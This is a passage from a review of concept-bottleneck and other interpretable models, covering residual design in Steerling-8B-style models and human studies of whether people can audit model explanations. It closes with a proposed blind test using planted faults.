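However, Barbiero and colleagues left the unlabelled concepts out of the calculation. They also seem to have left out the residual, because the score fell to almost zero when they kept only 16 labelled concepts, which couldn't happen if the residual were included. The test therefore measures how concentrated the labelled part is, but not how much of the whole model's prediction depends on it. Keeping only 16 concepts also made the predictions worse.

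### Keeping the residual away from the concepts

*The Standard Interpretable Model* is mainly a theory of how to design interpretable models. It starts from three requirements for a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. The model must use each concept as the user does, base its output only on the concepts, and combine them in a way the user can follow. Barbiero and colleagues accept that a model meeting these requirements can lose information, and propose adding a residual under two conditions, isolation and consistency.

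Isolation means that the residual can't influence how the concept part learns. Suppose that a model predicts a token from a concept part F(c) and a residual r(x):

output = F(c) + r(x)

If F and the residual both learn from the error of their summed output, the residual can learn parts of the task that the concepts could have handled. Barbiero and colleagues instead train F on its own error. The residual then learns to correct F's predictions, but its training does not change F. Switching off the residual after training leaves exactly the model that training F alone would have produced.

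Consistency means that changing a concept has the same effect on the whole model's logits as on those of the concept part. Here is an invented case in which a story about a cat continues with either "purred" or "barked":

| | Logit of "purred" | Logit of "barked" |
|---|---|---|
| Concept part, "cat" = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Concept part, "cat" = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Residual | 3 | 0 |
| Whole model, "cat" = 1 | 5 | 1 |
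| Whole model, "cat" = 0 | 3 | 1 |

Setting "cat" to 0 lowers the logit of "purred" by 2 in both the concept part and the whole model, so the model is consistent. The concept part alone now predicts "barked", but the whole model still predicts "purred" because the residual also contains information about the cat. In a consistent model, a correction changes the logits by the same amount as in the concept part alone, but it may not change the output.

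### Comparing four concept models

Barbiero and colleagues compared four concept models with an ordinary language model. All five used the same small transformer and trained on simple stories for children, with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. The concept models had 623 concepts. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens among which a model is still undecided, and how strongly a change to a concept affected the predicted next token:

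| Model | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (concepts only) | more than 10 times that of the ordinary model | strongest |
| Unconstrained residual | within a small factor of the ordinary model | about a third of the strict model's |
| Steerling-like | within a small factor of the ordinary model | weakest, but measured differently |
| Isolated and consistent residual | lowest of the four | about twice that with an unconstrained residual |

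The strict model's result shows how incomplete 623 concepts are, even for simple stories. The unconstrained residual restored most of the lost quality but also did much of what the concepts had done. With the isolated residual, the model predicted text better and its concepts had about twice as much effect. That effect was the same whether the residual was on or off, as consistency requires.

The Steerling-like model's low score may be partly due to how it was tested. The researchers changed concept scores directly in the other models, but in this one they added embeddings to early layers of the transformer, so the rest of the network could weaken the effect. They also measured the total probability of words related to a group of concepts. In the Steerling-like model, suppressing the group brought that probability close to zero, and adding the group raised it about as high as in the strict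 model.

### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "is an artefact of model design". Their comparison supports part of this claim. Isolating the residual led to better predictions and more influential concepts than leaving it unconstrained, so the concepts' weak influence in the unconstrained model was partly due to poor design.

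Part of the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy remains. Switching off the isolated residual returned perplexity to about the level of the strict model. The model therefore predicts poorly from its interpretable concepts alone and needs unnamed information to predict accurately. Turning the residual on makes the correct token several times more probable on average, but the design gives an inspector no way to explain that improvement.

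The paper's own theory leads to the same conclusion: if the concepts are incomplete, no design that uses only those concepts can recover the missing information. A better list of concepts would reduce the amount missing. A residual lets information bypass the concepts, which breaks the requirement that the output depend only on them. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of the paper, defends a similar compromise in his argument for benign leakage.

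When the residual is isolated, the concept part is a complete model that can run on its own, so an auditor can compare its choice of token with the whole model's and look more closely wherever they differ. In the cat example, this would reveal that the residual had overridden the correction. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the concept part and the residual could favour the same token for different reasons.

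The models in this comparison had between 4 and 10 million parameters, about a thousandth of Steerling-8B's size. The one with the isolated residual also had about 40% more parameters than the ordinary model, which may have helped it. A good larger-scale test would be to add a third version, with an isolated residual, to Guide Labs' 1.5-billion-parameter experiment and measure that version's loss with the residual on and off.

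## Experiments on whether people can audit these models

Most measurements of auditability so far have not involved anyone inspecting a model. Researchers use circuit size, concept accuracy and the response to interventions as proxies because they are easy to compute. But an inspector can misread a small circuit, and a model can get every concept right while basing its label on something else.

Intervention tests also tend to assume a corrector who is never wrong. In the "human intervention" test in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program, not a person, adds the top-ranked concept of the correct class to an image's caption. This raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes the model most often got wrong, but making the edit requires already knowing the correct class. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also simulates the person. Its simulation relies on information a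 real user would not have, because it corrects only misclassified images and, in one version, uses the dataset to find concepts that are absent from the image.

A direct test of whether people can audit a model gives them the model and scores them on a task. They might have to predict its output for a new input, tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or find a fault that the researchers planted, such as classifying birds by the background. People who do well on one of these tasks won't necessarily do well on another. For example, someone who correctly predicts that a model will overprice an apartment may still accept the model's price.

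### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a formula that added up contributions from either two features or eight. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its result. Both formulas gave the same price for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation. The visible two-feature formula is close to what bottleneck designers aim for, although it isn't a neural network with a bottleneck.

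People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. But they followed its prices no more closely than people who had the eight-feature version with its formula hidden, even though people would on average have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting the model's price.

To test whether people notice large mistakes, the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the price by $700,000.

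| Experiment | People | Set-up | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the large mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Typical US prices | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

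Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. This fits the table, because the effect disappeared when people had already thought about the apartment or when a message pointed out its odd combination of rooms. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's output stayed on the screen and may have influenced their final estimates. These guesses can't be the whole explanation, because the effect came back in Experiment 4, which left them out. Showing more of a complicated model didn't help either, as people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst of all at predicting its output.

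However, the researchers had designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue bathrooms. The visible formula helped experts find a weakness in the model, though it made people worse at checking individual prices. Gao and colleagues predicted their bracket model's mistakes in a similar way, and Delfosse and colleagues found the wrong goal in Pong by reading a decision tree. Visible internals may therefore be more useful for studying a model in advance than for checking its answers one at a time. But in all three cases the inspectors had built or trained the models, and nobody measured how often such inspectors miss a fault or report one that isn't there.

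### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation on 950 people. GradCAM adds a heatmap to an ordinary network after training. BagNet scores small regions of an image separately and adds up the scores, so information from distant regions can't mix the way it does in an ordinary network. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare regions of the image with example patches from training images.

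In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was right. In another, they saw four predictions with explanations and picked the right one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers hid the names of the classes so that people had to use the explanations instead of their own knowledge. The results for bird photographs were:

| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right prediction picked from four, when the model was right |
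|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. GradCAM and BagNet are the closest comparison of an ordinary model with a restricted one, and neither was consistently better. On birds, the gap between the percentages of right and wrong predictions that people accepted was 5 points with GradCAM and 18 with BagNet. On ImageNet, it was 16 points with GradCAM and 2 with BagNet. When asked to pick the right bird from four options, people succeeded much more often with GradCAM than with BagNet. But when the model was wrong, they picked the true species only 26% of the time with GradCAM and 32% with BagNet. The underlying networks also differ, so these results don't isolate the effect of the restriction.

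BagNet's results show that an explanation can be exact and still be hard to use. The model always chooses the class whose heatmap contains the most evidence, so people only had to compare four heatmaps to identify its choice. They succeeded 50% of the time when the model was right and 30% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart.

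*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, and for hiding numbers that the prototype models use. Hiding them may have put ProtoPNet and ProtoTree at a disadvantage, but the full explanations would have been harder to read. ProtoTree can take ten steps to decide, which people in a pilot study found overwhelming, so the main study asked participants to make only the last two.

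People still liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk task, or 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one. People's preference for explanations is therefore poor evidence that explanations help them find errors.

### How many concepts can people check?

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) had 125 people tick which concepts they could see in a photograph. A formula turned the ticks into scores for four possible classes, and people then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

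| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column uses the class that scored highest from each person's ticks. The researchers chose only photographs for which correct ticks would lead to the model's actual output, so any score below 100% is due entirely to people's mistakes in recognising concepts. A real audit would be harder, because the explanation could also be wrong.

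Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. They base this limit on how well people recognised the concepts, how long they took and which explanations they preferred, not on how well they predicted the model's output, which hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. When people chose among explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6% preferred 64. If the time per photograph kept rising at the same rate as concepts were added, checking the 112 concepts in Koh and colleagues' bird model would take more than two minutes per bird.

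### When people make the corrections

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) replaced the simulated corrector with people. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs with help from a concept model that got 70% of them right. The seven who edited concepts were right 78.6% of the time, and the others 78.0%. The study had too few participants to detect a moderate benefit.

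In a larger experiment, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model that was either 98.9% or 81.3% accurate. People played better when they saw the model's concepts, such as the total value of their cards, than when they saw only its advice (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). Editing the concepts did not significantly improve their play further.

The edits often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's answer. Furby and colleagues infer that the model weighted the concepts differently from the people correcting them. People also made many of the edits by moving the sliders to see how the model would respond, not to correct the concepts. In the dermatology study, only 14 of 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis.

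Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran a larger and better controlled test with 705 people. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones, and another sorted photographs of two sparrow species. Both models had only six concepts. Each person judged ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong, and received one of four levels of support. The percentages of birds that people classified correctly were:

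| Support | All birds | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Model's label | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two columns, and rounding makes them uncertain by up to 5 points. The only statistically significant differences in this breakdown were the gains over no support on birds that the model got right. The concepts seem to have helped people accept right answers rather than reject wrong ones. On birds that the model got wrong, people apparently did best with no support.

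The results for emails were more encouraging. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its label (p = 0.047). This is direct evidence that concepts can help people spot errors. But Bogani and colleagues report no significant gain for people who saw the same information and could also edit the concepts, so the experiment needs repeating.

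People in the study left most of the model's mistakes alone. They edited 33% of the bird concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. At these rates, editing would fix more concepts than it spoiled only if the model got more than about 13% of the bird concepts or 29% of the email concepts wrong. This assumes that every edit stayed in place, but people may have reversed some after seeing their effect.

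About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. The rest classified 86% of the birds correctly, significantly more than the 79% classified correctly by people who saw only the label. The people who chose to edit may have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because leaving out the people who never edited made no difference for emails. The researchers also chose bird photographs in which every concept was clearly visible, which made corrections easier than usual.

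In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), annotators could spread probability over several answers, for example 70% for a brown wing and 30% for a grey one. Uncertainty in the corrections had a large effect on how well they worked, but training the models on uncertain labels made little difference. Many annotators gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%, partly because a bird can have more than one colour, but probably also because they were overconfident.

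Simulations suggest that mistaken corrections are especially harmful when a model has learned from unreliable labels. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy once every concept was correct. For models trained on noisy labels, even slight errors in the corrections caused a further marked drop in accuracy. People are likely to make such errors, since participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study missed more than a quarter of the concepts in a photograph when they had only eight to check.

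### Readable names and correct accounts

Concept names also have to make sense to people. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people tried to find the odd one out among five images and to name the concept a group of images shared. These tasks test whether people can recognise a concept, but not whether they can tell how a model uses it.

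Madsen and colleagues ran a similar study on the names of Steerling-8B's labelled concepts, which a language model had written. For each of 100 concepts, they collected words that were unusually common in training passages with that label:

lift of a word = its probability in passages with the concept / its probability in all passages

If a word makes up 0.2% of the words in passages about a concept and 0.01% of the words overall, its lift is 20. Nine annotators saw only these word lists. They wrote their own name for each list they judged and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly its words formed a recognisable concept. The average rating was 3.52, with 55% of ratings at 4 or 5 and 17% at 1 or 2. The annotators agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43, which means that a little under half of the variation in ratings came from differences between concepts.

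Eight annotators then rated how well different names fitted the word lists of 34 of these concepts, without knowing where each name came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98, and the names the annotators had written themselves averaged 3.50. Names belonging to other, related concepts averaged only 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them, so the annotators were not just approving any plausible name.

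Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the study supports their naming method rather than each of the roughly 33,000 names. They also note that some concepts needed specialist knowledge, and that the annotators judged word lists instead of the original passages. A more important limit for auditing is that the word lists came from the labelled training data rather than the model's behaviour, so the results would have been the same if Steerling-8B had never been trained.

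A readable concept name can therefore give an incorrect account of a decision. Suppose a concept named "legal contracts" also becomes active for any formal letter. An inspector who saw that name beside a prediction about a letter would wrongly conclude that the model had detected a contract. To check the account, the inspector would have to find out when the concept becomes active and whether changing it changes the output as the name suggests.

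Ramaswamy and colleagues found that explanations of an ordinary image classifier can be readable but unreliable. They explained the same model using two different collections of images. One explanation attributed the class "hockey arena" to grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards, and the other attributed it to playthings and roads. Both lists are easy to understand, but a user who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

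### A blind test with planted faults

None of these experiments asked people to find an unknown fault in both a bottlenecked model and an ordinary one. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier study that came fairly close. Researchers trained a concept model, changed which concepts occurred together, and then had people choose which concepts to remove from the model. Removing the concepts people chose worked better than removing random ones and almost as well as retraining the model. This suggests that named concepts can help people repair a model, but the participants already knew they were supposed to remove something.

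A decisive study would train bottlenecked and ordinary models on the same data and plant a fault in half of each kind. Inspectors wouldn't know which models were faulty or what the fault might be. They would have equal time and the same number of test inputs, and those with an ordinary model would get the best available tools for explaining it. A list of concepts would reveal the type of model to the inspectors, but researchers could hide it from the people scoring the inspectors' reports by removing such clues first.

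If every fault appeared in a named concept, the test would favour concept models. Some faults should therefore involve leakage or a side channel, and others should resemble the agent that steered by patches of noise, where the highlighted patches suggest the wrong explanation. Another group of inspectors could receive explanations taken from an unrelated model. If they were as confident in their reports as inspectors given the real explanations, the explanations would be making people confident without telling them anything useful about the model.

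The main result would be how many faulty models the inspectors identified and how many sound ones they wrongly reported as faulty. Both numbers are necessary because an inspector who reports every model as faulty will never miss a fault. The study should also measure whether inspectors can predict what a model will do when part of the input changes, since this tests whether they understand the fault as well as whether they suspect one. If each inspector examined one faulty model, a study with about 80 inspectors per group would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the share of faults found from 60% to 80%.
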